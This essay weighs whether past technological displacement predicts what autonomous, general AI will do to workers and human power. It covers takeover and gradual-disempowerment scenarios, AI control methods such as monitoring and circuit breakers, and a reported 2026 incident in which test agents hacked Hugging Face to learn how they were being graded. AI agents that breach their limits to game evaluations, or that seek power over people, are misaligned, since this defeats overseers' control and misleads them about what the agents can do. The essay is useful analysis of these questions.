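# Tool or agent: whether past technological displacement predicts displacement by autonomous AI

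## What the comparison with past technology claims

When power looms ruined the hand weavers of nineteenth-century Britain, the mill owners gained. New technology has often caused one group to lose its income or standing while another gained by owning or using the machine. Many people now use that record to judge what artificial intelligence (AI) will do to workers, professions and whole societies. Critics answer that the record may be a poor guide, because AI systems may come to act on their own, do almost any work, spread quickly and leave the people they displace with no other work to move into. A power loom needed an owner to buy it, house it and sell its cloth, and it is unclear who would gain from a loom that could also run the mill.

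The idea is old. *Beyond Job Displacement*, by the economists Autor and Thompson (2026), quotes Aristotle's remark that if the shuttle wove without a hand to guide it, masters would have no need of slaves. In Aristotle's example, there are still masters, and they own the cloth. The dispute about AI is largely over whether humans would still be in charge and own what the machines produce.

### The terms

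A *vested interest* is a group's established claim to income, status or power, such as a landowner's rents or a craftsman's trade. *Displacement* is the loss of such a claim because a new technology lets others do without the group. The people who gain from displacement are the *human winners*. Displaced people may still find a *niche*, meaning work or a social role in which they are worth paying or listening to.

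Losses can be relative or absolute. Suppose a landowner's income rises from 100 to 150 over a generation while the economy grows from 1,000 to 3,000. The landowner earns more, but their share of the economy falls from 10% to 5%, which is a *relative loss*. A weaver whose earnings fall from 100 to 50 suffers an *absolute loss*. AI could cause relative losses without absolute ones on a large scale, since people might grow richer while losing their say in how the world runs.

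A *tool* achieves nothing until a person directs its use, whereas an *agent* pursues a goal by choosing its own steps. Computer scientists have never agreed on a stricter definition of an agent, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven attempts. Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it, which would include a thermostat. Franklin and Graesser (1997) required a system to pursue "its own agenda", while Wooldridge (1999) required only autonomous action towards the system's "design objectives". This difference matters for displacement because a machine that meets its designer's objectives leaves the designer better off, while one that pursues its own agenda may not. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines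 an AI agent in a way that covers both kinds of machine, as an AI that can plan towards goals, adapt through tasks of many steps and act on its environment "with little to no human oversight".

The *principal* is the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts. The term comes from law and economics, where a client is an attorney's principal and shareholders are the principals of a company's directors. An AI system can be an agent and still have a principal. If it serves that principal faithfully, some human benefits, as happened with the loom.

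*Autonomy* is how far a system works without human direction. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade it on a scale adapted from self-driving cars. At the bottom, the system can act only as its principal dictates. In the middle, it performs most tasks alone but relies on the principal for critical decisions. At the top, it performs all tasks without oversight or control. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) quotes an older definition from Wooldridge and Jennings, in which agents operate "without the direct intervention of humans or others". Autonomy in this sense does not imply that the system has goals of its own, since it is possible to work alone on someone else's behalf, as a night watchman does.

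Engineers also use "tools", confusingly, to mean the browsers, file stores and other software that an AI agent can call. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 such tools, distinguishes an agent's tools, which determine what actions it can take, from its autonomy, which depends on how people configure the system. A coding agent that carries out many steps from a single prompt has a good deal of autonomy, whichever programs it calls.

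*Generality* is the range of tasks a system can do, and it varies separately from autonomy. A driverless taxi is autonomous but can only drive. The most general system would be a *general substitute*, a technology that can replace a worker in nearly every task, including newly created ones. Intelligent machines could learn the new jobs too and do them more efficiently than people, leaving workers "nothing to switch to", as the economist Anton Korinek puts it in Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*.

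### Two opposite uses of history

Bankers and many economists cite the past to reassure people about AI. Their favourite example is farming, which employed about 41% of American workers in 1900 and 2% in 2000, according to Quartz's *Every automation wave in history created more jobs than it destroyed* (2026); the displaced workers and their descendants moved into other work. Autor and Thompson add that roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in specialties that did not exist in 1940. Goldman Sachs, quoted in Transformer, says that predictions of a shrinking need for human labour "have a long history but a poor track record". Some versions of the argument offer little more than one failed forecast about one technology. For example, Brian Moynihan, the chief executive of Bank of America, recalls economists predicting in 1969 that computers would eliminate all management roles, but the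 bank now employs some 20,000 managers (Fortune, 2026).

The mechanism behind these examples is that a machine makes something cheaper, so its owners and customers have money left over to spend on other goods and services, which somebody has to supply. People who overlook this and treat the amount of work as fixed commit what economists call the "lump of labour fallacy". The last step of the mechanism matters because, until now, people have always supplied those other goods and services.

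Even on its own terms, the reassurance applies to totals and not to each worker. Autor and Thompson point out that new expertise typically benefits different workers from those whose expertise has become obsolete. Factory workers who lost their jobs to automation, for example, rarely became programmers. The economist Simon Johnson goes further in *Why the Power of Technology Rarely Goes to the People*, an MIT Sloan Management Review interview about the book *Power and Progress*. He argues that deliberate decisions shaped who gained and who lost from each technology, and that the idea that everything always worked out is a myth.

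Others cite history as a warning that humanity may not be able to live off its ownership of AI. Landed elites owned most of the capital when industrialisation began, and they still lost their dominance.

The objection that AI may be an agent applies to both the comforting and the alarming uses of the comparison. When hand weavers lost to mill owners and landowners lost ground to industrialists, other people collected the gains. Anyone who dismisses the comforting precedent because a loom is unlike an AI system has to dismiss the alarming one too, since a steam engine had no more autonomy than a loom. If the objection succeeds, it removes evidence from both sides but provides no forecast.

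### What an inference from past cases needs

An argument from precedent holds that earlier technologies had certain features, those features produced a certain outcome, and AI shares the features, so the same outcome is likely. If AI lacks the relevant feature, the length of the record adds nothing to the argument, just as two centuries of flood records are of little use in predicting earthquakes.

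The reassurance carries over to autonomous AI only if people are still needed for some of the work, change is slow enough for them to move into that work, and whoever receives the gains keeps spending them on things that other people make or do. For the warning to carry over, new wealth must arise outside the old owners' hands, and the newcomers must be able to keep it.

The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) argues that mass unemployment caused by AI would be unprecedented, but grants that this does not make it impossible. It then cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who wrote that the Industrial Revolution is "not a template" for technological change that raises productivity while sharply cutting labour's share of national income. The article uses this point against alarmists, but it equally weakens the case for reassurance. If the Industrial Revolution is not a template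 for such technology, nobody can infer from it that the technology would turn out well.

Critics of the comparison must also show that AI differs from past technologies in the features that produced the old outcomes, since every technology differs from its predecessors somehow. Autor and Thompson reject two commonly proposed differences. AI is not the first technology to do things once thought uniquely human, since machines that sewed clothes or processed information did so too. Nor did earlier automation move predictably from less skilled to more skilled work, so that workers could see it coming. The factories of the Industrial Revolution replaced highly skilled artisans and left people the simple, gruelling work. The difference Autor and Thompson accept is that AI learns from examples. Earlier machines followed rules that people had written down, so they could not do tasks that people could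 perform but not explain, such as recognising a friend's face in a baby photograph. That limit did a lot to preserve human work, so its removal is a relevant difference. How much it matters depends on what else AI turns out to be unable to do, which we cannot learn from the past. The economist Paul Krugman similarly thinks that surveys of earlier technological change give context for scenarios about AI but cannot be used to predict what will happen next.

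### Three outcomes that people run together

"Displacement by AI" can mean that some people lose to other people, as weavers lost to mill owners. Most studies of jobs and wages are about this kind of displacement.

Displacement can also mean that most people lose to a few. Autor and Thompson note that about 60% of value added in industrialised economies goes to labour. If machines did everything better and more cheaply, most people would have nothing to sell, and income would flow to the owners of productive resources, who might be "a tiny subset of humanity". The machines would have to be able to replace people across all kinds of work, but they wouldn't need goals of their own. Perfect obedience would only strengthen the owners' position.

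It can also mean *disempowerment* in the full sense, where people in general, owners included, lose their influence over the economy, the state and the future. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales (2024) calls a condition very close to this "disenfranchisement". Under Bales's definition, a single human dictator who still steered civilisation would be enough to rule it out. Bales separates it from "incapacitation", in which people lose the capacity to build flourishing lives. Humanity could be disenfranchised without being incapacitated, in which case people would lose relative power but live as comfortably as before.

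AI systems might bring about that outcome by seizing power, a possibility that Bales examines at length while doubting that AI will seek power insatiably. They might also do so without seizing power, by making the world so complex that people can no longer understand or shape it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It reports that experts disagree widely about how likely such scenarios are.

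Evidence about one outcome tells us little about the others. We can't learn much from lay-off figures, for example, about whether owners can control their machines. Remedies for one outcome also work poorly for the others. Autor and Thompson propose giving everyone a stake in productive assets from birth, which would help if a few people held all the gains, but much less if owners of every kind had lost control.

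### Where "tool" and "agent" came from

The contrast between tools and agents entered the debate through worries about safety and was only later applied to jobs. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, assessed the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. The institute pictured such a machine as an agent that would try to maximise some quantity. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) offered Google Maps as an example of the alternative, a tool. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore.

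Karnofsky argued that a tool and an agent differ in a single step. Both calculate which action would maximise a given parameter, using a fixed set of data. A tool then reports that action and its likely consequences to the user, whereas an agent carries it out. Programmers can leave out the execution wherever it can be separated from the calculation. Karnofsky thought this "tool mode" should be the default picture of advanced AI, because practically all software already worked that way. Some people objected that rival teams would build agents anyway, to gain power quickly. Karnofsky replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore theories of safe design, so the remedy was security measures to stop them.

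The essayist Gwern Branwen answered in 2016, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that competition would gradually replace tools with agents. One reason was that human oversight limits a system's speed. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading system takes over each decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the system's speed, and the better the algorithm gets, the more performance the system loses by keeping the overseer. Another reason was that customers would rather be driven somewhere than told how to drive there. Branwen also argued that agents learn better because they can choose what to try next. The Go program AlphaGo began by predicting the moves in records of human games and became superhuman only after playing against itself. Branwen conceded that regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow the shift, but expected the competitive pressure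 to persist.

This explains why firms would hand over one decision after another. It does not show that they would stop collecting the profits, since a trading firm that dismisses its traders still owns the trading account. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) also questioned modelling advanced AI on a single rational decision-maker, and argued that narrower AI services could outcompete agents economically.

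The historian Yuval Noah Harari brought the contrast to a wide public with *Nexus* (2024). Writing about the book in *Artificial Intelligence*, he distinguishes AI from the printing press as an agent that makes decisions by itself. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, objects that agency requires forethought and intention, which machines lack. He and Margaryan are partly using different definitions of agency, and who gains depends less on whether a machine has intentions than on whether anyone still has to direct it and is able to do so.

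Some people hold that autonomous, general AI differs so much from past machines that their history gives no grounds for reassurance or alarm. Others expect AI to stay under human control and to benefit some people and harm others, as machines always have. Still others accept that AI may be an agent but deny that this makes it unprecedented, because human agents, including hired soldiers, have turned on the people who brought them in. The disagreement is about who won and who lost in past displacements, how far present AI systems act on their own, whether displaced people will find new work, how much the speed of change matters, and whether owning AI would keep people in power.

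## The case that autonomous AI breaks the pattern

The claim that AI breaks with the past can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Past technologies needed people to direct them and to do the work that machines could not.
2. The gains therefore went to people, and even the losers stayed useful to others as workers, soldiers, taxpayers and customers.
3. AI that is both autonomous and general would need people for neither purpose.
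4. The outcomes of past displacement therefore do not carry over to such AI.

Many people who make the argument want a bolder conclusion, that no human group would come out ahead, but these premises don't establish it. The weak step is the "therefore" in the second premise. Mill owners gained because they owned the looms, not because the looms needed minding, and the people who minded them often earned very little. The need for human labour explains why a displaced weaver could still hope to find another employer.

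### Machines that decide

In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, a 2024 interview with the magazine Noema, Harari extends his contrast between AI and the printing press to every earlier invention. For example, people chose which cities to destroy with an atom bomb. An AI could make such choices itself, and could eventually decide which new AIs to develop.

The point about developing new AIs is the most important. Even if a printing press could choose which books to print, someone would still have to build the next press. An AI system that designed its successors could determine their purpose without anyone having chosen it.

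Harari's other examples are banks, companies and universities that let AI decide on loans, hiring and admissions. In each case people give up decisions but may still keep the benefits, and a bank's directors can still switch to a different system if the loans go bad.

Harari gives one reason to think that people might be unable to take decisions back from AI. He says that no democratic revolution toppled a Roman emperor, but that generals, governors and relatives overthrew, killed or manipulated dozens. A dictator who relies on AI takes on a far more capable subordinate. This is a reasonable warning, but it fits poorly with Harari's claim that AI is "completely new", because it relies on a very old pattern of human behavior.

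### Why institutions have served people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller version of the argument. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well because all three depended on people taking part.

People influence these institutions explicitly when they vote or choose what to buy. They also have implicit influence, because an institution that depends on human work and thought has to keep its people alive and reasonably willing. Kulveit and colleagues think we overlook the implicit influence because we have never seen an institution without it. If AI took over the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence would weaken. AI would also be better than people at pursuing whatever rewards institutions already offer for harmful behaviour. People could eventually lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes,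 and perhaps even to feed themselves. This could happen without a sudden leap in AI's abilities or an AI that seeks power.

Firms pay people because they need labour, and people then spend their wages, which guides what firms produce. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, wages would shrink as a share of income and households would have less influence over production. Managers might also hand investment and purchasing decisions to AI. Kulveit and colleagues consider both relative and absolute losses, and in the worst case people could no longer buy necessities.

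In an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast released in January 2026, the computer scientist David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told Rob Wiblin how relative losses could turn into absolute ones. Duvenaud expects that life might be comfortable for a long time while the machine economy keeps doubling, but that eventually something basic, such as land or energy, becomes scarce. A family living on an acre then looks "criminally decadent", because the same acre could power millions of artificial minds. The price of keeping people alive rises faster than their income.

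States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Duvenaud argues that democracy spread because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built stronger armies and more productive economies. A government that was funded by taxes on AI profits, and used machines to fight and administer, would have much less reason to care what its citizens thought. Kulveit and colleagues compare this situation to that of rentier states, which are funded largely by oil or other natural resources and so depend less on taxing their people.

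The comparison supports only part of the case. Oil revenue has made some ruling families extremely rich and powerful, so the comparison is evidence that most people can lose their hold on the state, but not that everyone can. The order of events also matters, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

Culture needed people because ideas could survive only in human minds. A creed that stopped its followers from working or raising children would tend to die out with them. If AI systems produced most of what people read and watched, and increasingly passed ideas to one another, beliefs that harmed people could still spread because they would depend less on people to survive. Even critics of the paper tend to find this point persuasive.

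People could try to use one institution to protect their place in another, for example by voting for laws that keep humans in work. *Position* (2025), the version of the paper published at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that this defence would wear away because companies that profited from replacing people would spend some of their wealth on changing the law and public opinion, which would let them replace more people.

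Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) sets out a similar spiral inside government. Public outrage makes human deliberation look inefficient, so officials delegate more to AI. They lose the ability to govern without it. Eventually nobody is competent to challenge what it does, and citizens' votes change very little.

Sahoo treats the result as irreversible, which is the hardest step to defend because governments have rebuilt lost expertise before. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) rightly makes permanence a separate condition. Under its definition, people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it, and dependence on machines does not guarantee either.

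### What generality and autonomy each remove

Harari emphasises autonomy, while most of the work in *Gradual Disempowerment* is done by generality. The two features have different effects.

| | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | A power loom. It needs minders, and there is plenty of other work that only people can do. | An AI that can do any office job but waits for someone to set each task and approve the result. It replaces most staff, but not the people who direct it. |
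| Autonomous | A driverless metro train. It replaces the driver, who can look for a different job. | An AI that can run an entire company. It replaces the staff and the managers as well. |

General AI removes the need for workers because it can also do the other jobs they might have moved to. But as long as it has to wait for instructions, the people who give them are scarce and can charge for their time, however many other jobs have gone. Autonomy removes the need for these operators and managers. Only AI that is both general and autonomous (the bottom right-hand cell) replaces both kinds of work, so the third premise has to mention both features. Present systems fall somewhere between the cells.

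But keeping a person in charge of each system may not preserve much human influence. *Who's in Charge* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, raises the possibility that teams of humans and AIs will outcompete people working alone even when the teams' output no longer reflects human values.

### The missing premise

None of the four cells rules out a human owner. Suppose an AI buys cotton, runs a mill and sells the cloth without human direction or employees, then pays the profits to the woman who owns the company. The third premise is true of this AI, but the owner still gets rich. The conclusion that no human wins requires a further premise, either that AI pursues its own ends, that it keeps what it gains, or that institutions are no longer accountable to anyone.

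In *The Argument for Near-Term Human Disempowerment Through AI*, Dung argues that AI capable of disempowering humanity is practically possible by 2100, and that incentives and poor coordination mean somebody will build it. Getting such AI to pursue the goals its designers intend (*alignment*) appears to be technically hard, so some of these systems will have goals of their own. Power is useful for almost any goal, so these systems will try to take it. If Dung is right, the mill owner's legal title is worth very little. But the argument depends heavily on alignment remaining unsolved.

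Some people think that even very capable AI could remain an extension of its user. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares using a *corrigible* AI (one that accepts correction) to walking on prosthetic legs, and using ordinary autonomous AI to hiring bearers to carry you in a sedan chair. The commenter admits that corrigibility is still more a concept than a technical plan.

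The premise that AI keeps what it gains comes from Kulveit and colleagues, who suggest that AIs may come to own themselves. The mill's AI would then earn money on its own account. Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, asks in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) why competition would favour self-ownership, since a human owner can let AIs make as much money as possible without oversight and compete just as well. In Duvenaud's less formal version, people remain the owners on paper but resemble a "useless head of state", and their claims gradually lose force in the machine economy.

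The premise that institutions stop answering to anyone is the most distinctive part of *Gradual Disempowerment*, and Sahoo relies on it too. This could happen even if every AI did exactly as it was told. The mill's AI would follow company policy, which other AIs had drafted to beat rival mills. The government's AIs would enforce regulations that no minister understood. If the mill's owner insisted on a gentler policy, her company would lose business to less scrupulous competitors. The premise requires competition to be so fierce, and institutions so hard to redirect, that even the richest and best-informed people cannot protect themselves.

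Harari warns that we will lose control, but he does not say whether this would happen because AI would have different goals from ours or because the people who nominally run our institutions would no longer control them.

### How much power AI would need

AI could gain power without people losing any, so the missing premise is still needed. Bales shows that treating power as a fixed quantity confuses two meanings of the word. *Power-over* is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't, and *power-to* is the capacity to do a wide range of things. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and gains a great deal of power-to, but the patients gain some as well. Arguments that AI will seek power rest on the fact that money and technology help with most goals, so they are about power-to and do not show that anybody else becomes weaker.

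Even power-over need not disempower people. A good basketball coach, for example, tells players how to train, but with their consent and for their benefit. Bales reserves the word *domination* for illegitimate power over others. AI might seek it in order to use human labour or to stop people from switching it off. Both motives apply only if AI's abilities fall within what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone". A weak system could not control people, and an extremely strong one would have no reason to, because it would gain little from their labour and have little to fear from them. It is also unclear whether AI would use force, since nations often find that trading with their neighbours takes fewer resources and is safer than conquering them.

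AI could instead harm people by taking resources they need, in which case the Goldilocks zone is irrelevant. But how much it took would depend on its goals. Bales contrasts a system that must advise on a single share purchase within a minute with one that must make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how. Systems like the first need few resources. Only goals like the second system's, which Bales calls *broadly scoped*, give a system reason to take nearly everything or steer the whole of civilisation.

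Bales lists ten claims that matter to the case for radical disempowerment. They include the claims that some AI systems will have broadly scoped goals, that people will be unable to make those goals compatible with human flourishing, that goal-driven systems will outnumber people, and that people will voluntarily hand these systems substantial power. The case does not need all ten claims, but it is notably weaker without them, and Bales considers the existing arguments for them speculative.

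Other outcomes fall between safety and ruin. In one of Bales's examples, humanity keeps most of Earth's resources and builds a flourishing society there, while AI systems control the rest of the Milky Way. Humanity would have almost no say in the future of civilisation as a whole, but some people would hesitate to call it disempowered.

Bales is writing about AI that seizes power, so the list does not apply directly to *Gradual Disempowerment*. A slow drift requires no force, and no single system in it needs broad goals. Bales mentions that many systems with narrow goals might together have the same effect as one with broad goals, but sets that possibility aside. Kulveit and colleagues therefore avoid several of the most doubtful claims on the list, but they have to explain why nobody who could stop the drift would do so.

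### Critics of *Gradual Disempowerment*

One criticism is that the paper leaves out politics. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that every feedback loop in such scenarios makes the danger worse. In these scenarios, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas in the past people have often fought over new technologies and changed their course. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

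Duvenaud had predicted conflict, but he expects citizens to lose. He told Wiblin that if 30% or 40% of people had no work and could protest all day, the state would collapse unless it restricted their freedom, and that it would no longer need them to turn up for work. Jedlička is therefore right that a smooth decline is unlikely, but resistance might still fail, since strikes worked partly because employers needed the strikers.

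*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* (2026) questions the framework's assumption that institutions serve people well enough today for their mistakes to be corrected. If that assumption is wrong, the analysis built on it needs another look. History partly supports this doubt. American cotton planters needed the people they enslaved, whose lives were terrible all the same, which counts against Duvenaud's claim that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed". Being useful protects people only if they can withhold their work or make demands in some other way. This weakens the claim that usefulness made institutions humane, but losing usefulness is still just as worrying, because people who can neither strike nor fight have fewer ways to defend the rights they already have.

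The most common objection is that the paper describes some people losing power to others. Davidson accepts that states may neglect citizens whose labour they no longer need, and that wealth may become extremely concentrated. But he argues that if AI is aligned, the owners of capital will still receive the income from it, and the few dozen people who run the leading companies and governments will have truthful advisers to warn them of trouble. He finds it hard to see why they would compete so recklessly that they all lost control. He guesses that a scenario where everyone loses power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

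Davidson does find one version coherent. In it, AI systems are somewhat misaligned but do not seek power, and around 20 leading developers compete to sell them. People prefer AIs that flatter them, and come to see warnings as attacks on their own side. To keep up with everyone else, they deploy systems that put more than 99% of the value toward the AI's own purposes and leave them the rest. This version again assumes that AI has goals of its own, though the assumption is milder than Dung's.

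Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a similar objection in the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*. He argued that if developers can cheaply align each AI with a particular person, that person can ask it whether a proposed arrangement will leave them powerless and, if so, choose another. The authors replied that AI systems will mostly work for companies and governments, not individuals. They think chief executives and prime ministers often serve the institutions they appear to lead, so an AI loyal to an institution could be disloyal to every person in it.

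They gave the example of a government whose internal factions argue over what goals to give its AI. The AI ends up with muddled instructions and a narrow focus on expanding one power structure, while everyone else is permanently marginalised. They also doubted that leaders would have time to take advice, because an organisation that waits days for its human managers to deliberate would fall behind once AIs can simulate a meeting in seconds.

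Part of this dispute is about the meaning of "aligned". Kulveit and colleagues count an AI as aligned if it does what its developer wants, and such an AI can still help a company act against the interests of nearly everyone. Greenblatt uses the word for AI that is loyal to particular people and gives them wise advice. Kulveit and colleagues may well be right that companies will not build that kind of AI by default, since an employer usually wants an assistant that puts the firm before the employee using it.

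The rest of the dispute is about how the last owners would lose their purchasing power. Another participant in the discussion asked how this would happen to shareholders, and why no politician would win an election by pointing out that people were starving while the state built gold statues to AI gods. The authors answer that competition could force each leader to hand over more control even if they all saw the danger. Duvenaud conceded in the interview with Wiblin that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people would not go on collecting some small rent forever, though he thinks they would be very vulnerable.

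Greenblatt replies to the point about competition that coordination may not be necessary. Corruption, rivalry and arms races waste resources and move power from some people to others, but they don't normally move it away from people altogether. Greenblatt expects that if shareholders and officials each selfishly try to keep what they have, and their AIs serve them competently, some of them will succeed.

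## The case that AI stays in human hands

Greenblatt expects some people to hold on to their power, which leaves open how many. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect that people in general will keep control of AI and that much of their work will consist of directing it. The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho instead explores a future in which a small elite controls AI and no longer needs anyone else.

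### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that AI, however important, is a tool "that we can and should remain in control of", and that staying in control requires no technical breakthrough. They call this their median forecast and admit they may be wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor want to ask about AI's future capability and power rather than its intelligence. Capability is what AI can do, and they define power as the ability to modify one's environment (close to what Bales calls power-to). People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors but can change the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare future AI with people who use AI, and see no useful sense in which AI could be more intelligent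 than those people.

Narayanan and Kapoor split the fear of losing control into two steps. First, AI systems gain more and more power as their capability rises, and then the powerful systems act against human interests. People who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, tend to think nobody can stop the first step, so they try to prevent the second through alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the first step instead. They accept that capability will probably keep rising, but want to stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. For example, an AI that could run a national power grid can't control it until somebody connects the AI to the grid.

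Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on people contributing something when they work with AI. In chess they no longer do, because the computer calculates so fast that a human partner can do little better than defer to it. Narayanan and Kapoor think few important tasks are like chess. When a task does need superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic system for the fast part and people keep control of the whole.

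In many other fields, they think, people already perform about as well as chance allows. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A tie would not refute either prediction, but a clear and lasting lead for AI would. A failure of the persuasion prediction would weaken their case more, because an AI that could talk its supervisors into anything could get around most limits on its power.

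### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that discussions of control concentrate on two extremes. One is alignment, which leaves safety decisions to the AI. They doubt that it can prevent misuse, because harm often depends on information unavailable to the AI. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email has no way to determine whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. The other extreme is to have a person approve every action. They expect that person to approve actions without scrutiny or lose business to a competitor with no such check. Branwen argued much the same about trading systems.

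They prefer the methods in between. Auditors can test a system before release and at intervals afterwards, and monitoring can alert an operator when the system behaves unexpectedly. A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and a circuit breaker stops it when it crosses a preset limit. Under the principle of *least privilege*, borrowed from computer security, engineers give each system only the access its task requires. They can also make its actions reversible.

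None of these methods requires the AI to mean well. Suppose a hospital uses an AI to order drugs. The AI has no access to the payroll, a circuit breaker blocks any order at least ten times larger than usual, and a pharmacist can cancel any other order within a day. Even an AI with terrible judgement could do only limited damage.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to adopt these limits mainly because of market forces, since badly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes. They point to driverless cars, where Waymo was cautious and prospered while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit were less careful and failed. They concede that social media turned out differently, because companies had less reason to be careful when it was hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, a large gap in an account of who will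 keep power.

In September 2025 their follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, added that many of the limits on AI lie outside the system, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. The guide also said controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that claim and five others, including the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. The project also published *AI 2027*, a scenario about machines taking over by 2030.

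### Directing AI as a job

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that as AI takes over more tasks, a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI and specifying what it should do. They think work has changed this much before. Most jobs before the Industrial Revolution involved manual labour, whereas factory workers today spend much of their time monitoring assembly lines, programming robots and dealing with breakdowns. Specification takes more work than it sounds, as clients find when they hire an outside firm to write software.

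The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, asks why AI could not manage AIs too. Companies could pay to record people managing AIs, then train the next model on the recordings. Narayanan and Kapoor foresee a constant temptation to let AI handle larger tasks from start to finish, but expect the added risk to hold companies back.

That check works only while people are the more reliable supervisors. Narayanan and Kapoor's own list of promising control methods includes language models that judge whether an action is safe, and simple AIs that oversee more capable ones. If those methods work well, one person may be able to supervise what used to take a hundred people, which would leave control in human hands, but only a few people would have it.

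Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did. But gradual spread does not show that a technology stays a tool. Electric motors remained tools because they cannot decide what to manufacture, and would have remained tools even if every factory had installed them within a year. An AI that can run a company without human direction does not become a tool just because companies take forty years to adopt it.

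Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that predictions of imminent superintelligence combine a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast it will get there. Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence is about the speed. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, suggests that "normal" is the wrong word if AI will gradually become able to replace people in much of what they do.

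Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they are not trying to see that far ahead. They say someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers. This modesty is sensible, and slow change would give people time to build the limits they recommend. But their theory therefore covers a period in which AI still needs direction, and it explains little about how that period might end.

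### What they revised in 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing gained access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan responded in September by revising several of their views in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026). They wrote that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are developing and testing a model, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, and so underestimated how quickly it could improve at particular skills such as hacking.

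They maintain that known methods would have prevented the attack. They also think the attack supports their expectation of gradual change, since the public learned about "rogue" agents while these were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. But they no longer make control sound easy, and now call it an unsolved problem. They are "cautiously optimistic" that it can keep pace with AI's abilities, given enough investment and the right policies.

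Kapoor and Narayanan's admission about precautions is the most damaging, because their original argument relied on self-interest to make companies careful, and one of the leading companies was careless anyway. This weakens the case for expecting companies to control AI without outside pressure, though it does not show that AI is uncontrollable. Kapoor and Narayanan now want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do.

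Kapoor and Narayanan have also clarified how much slow adoption can prove. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is a normal technology, and accepted their view of jobs but not their view of safety. They replied in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* that the arguments about jobs and safety are separate. Companies have to reorganise before AI changes their workforce, but an attacker can cause harm without waiting for that. Kapoor and Narayanan's case on misuse rests instead on helping defenders more than attackers, and on *resilience*, society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

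Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan published their most recent statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), in November, alongside the launch of a research organisation. They still expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects more than its abilities do. But they now plan to measure progress towards *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. In a footnote to the 2025 guide, they conceded that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves this. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written, although the three acknowledge rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to verify.

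Kapoor and Narayanan committed themselves to a clearer test of their normal-technology view in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), a joint statement with their opponents from the AI Futures Project. They agreed that the view will have failed or stopped being useful if companies develop and deploy "strong AGI" within the next decade. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do whatever people can. A slower arrival would not necessarily count against the view, even if it left people with equally little to do.

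### Who answers for an agent

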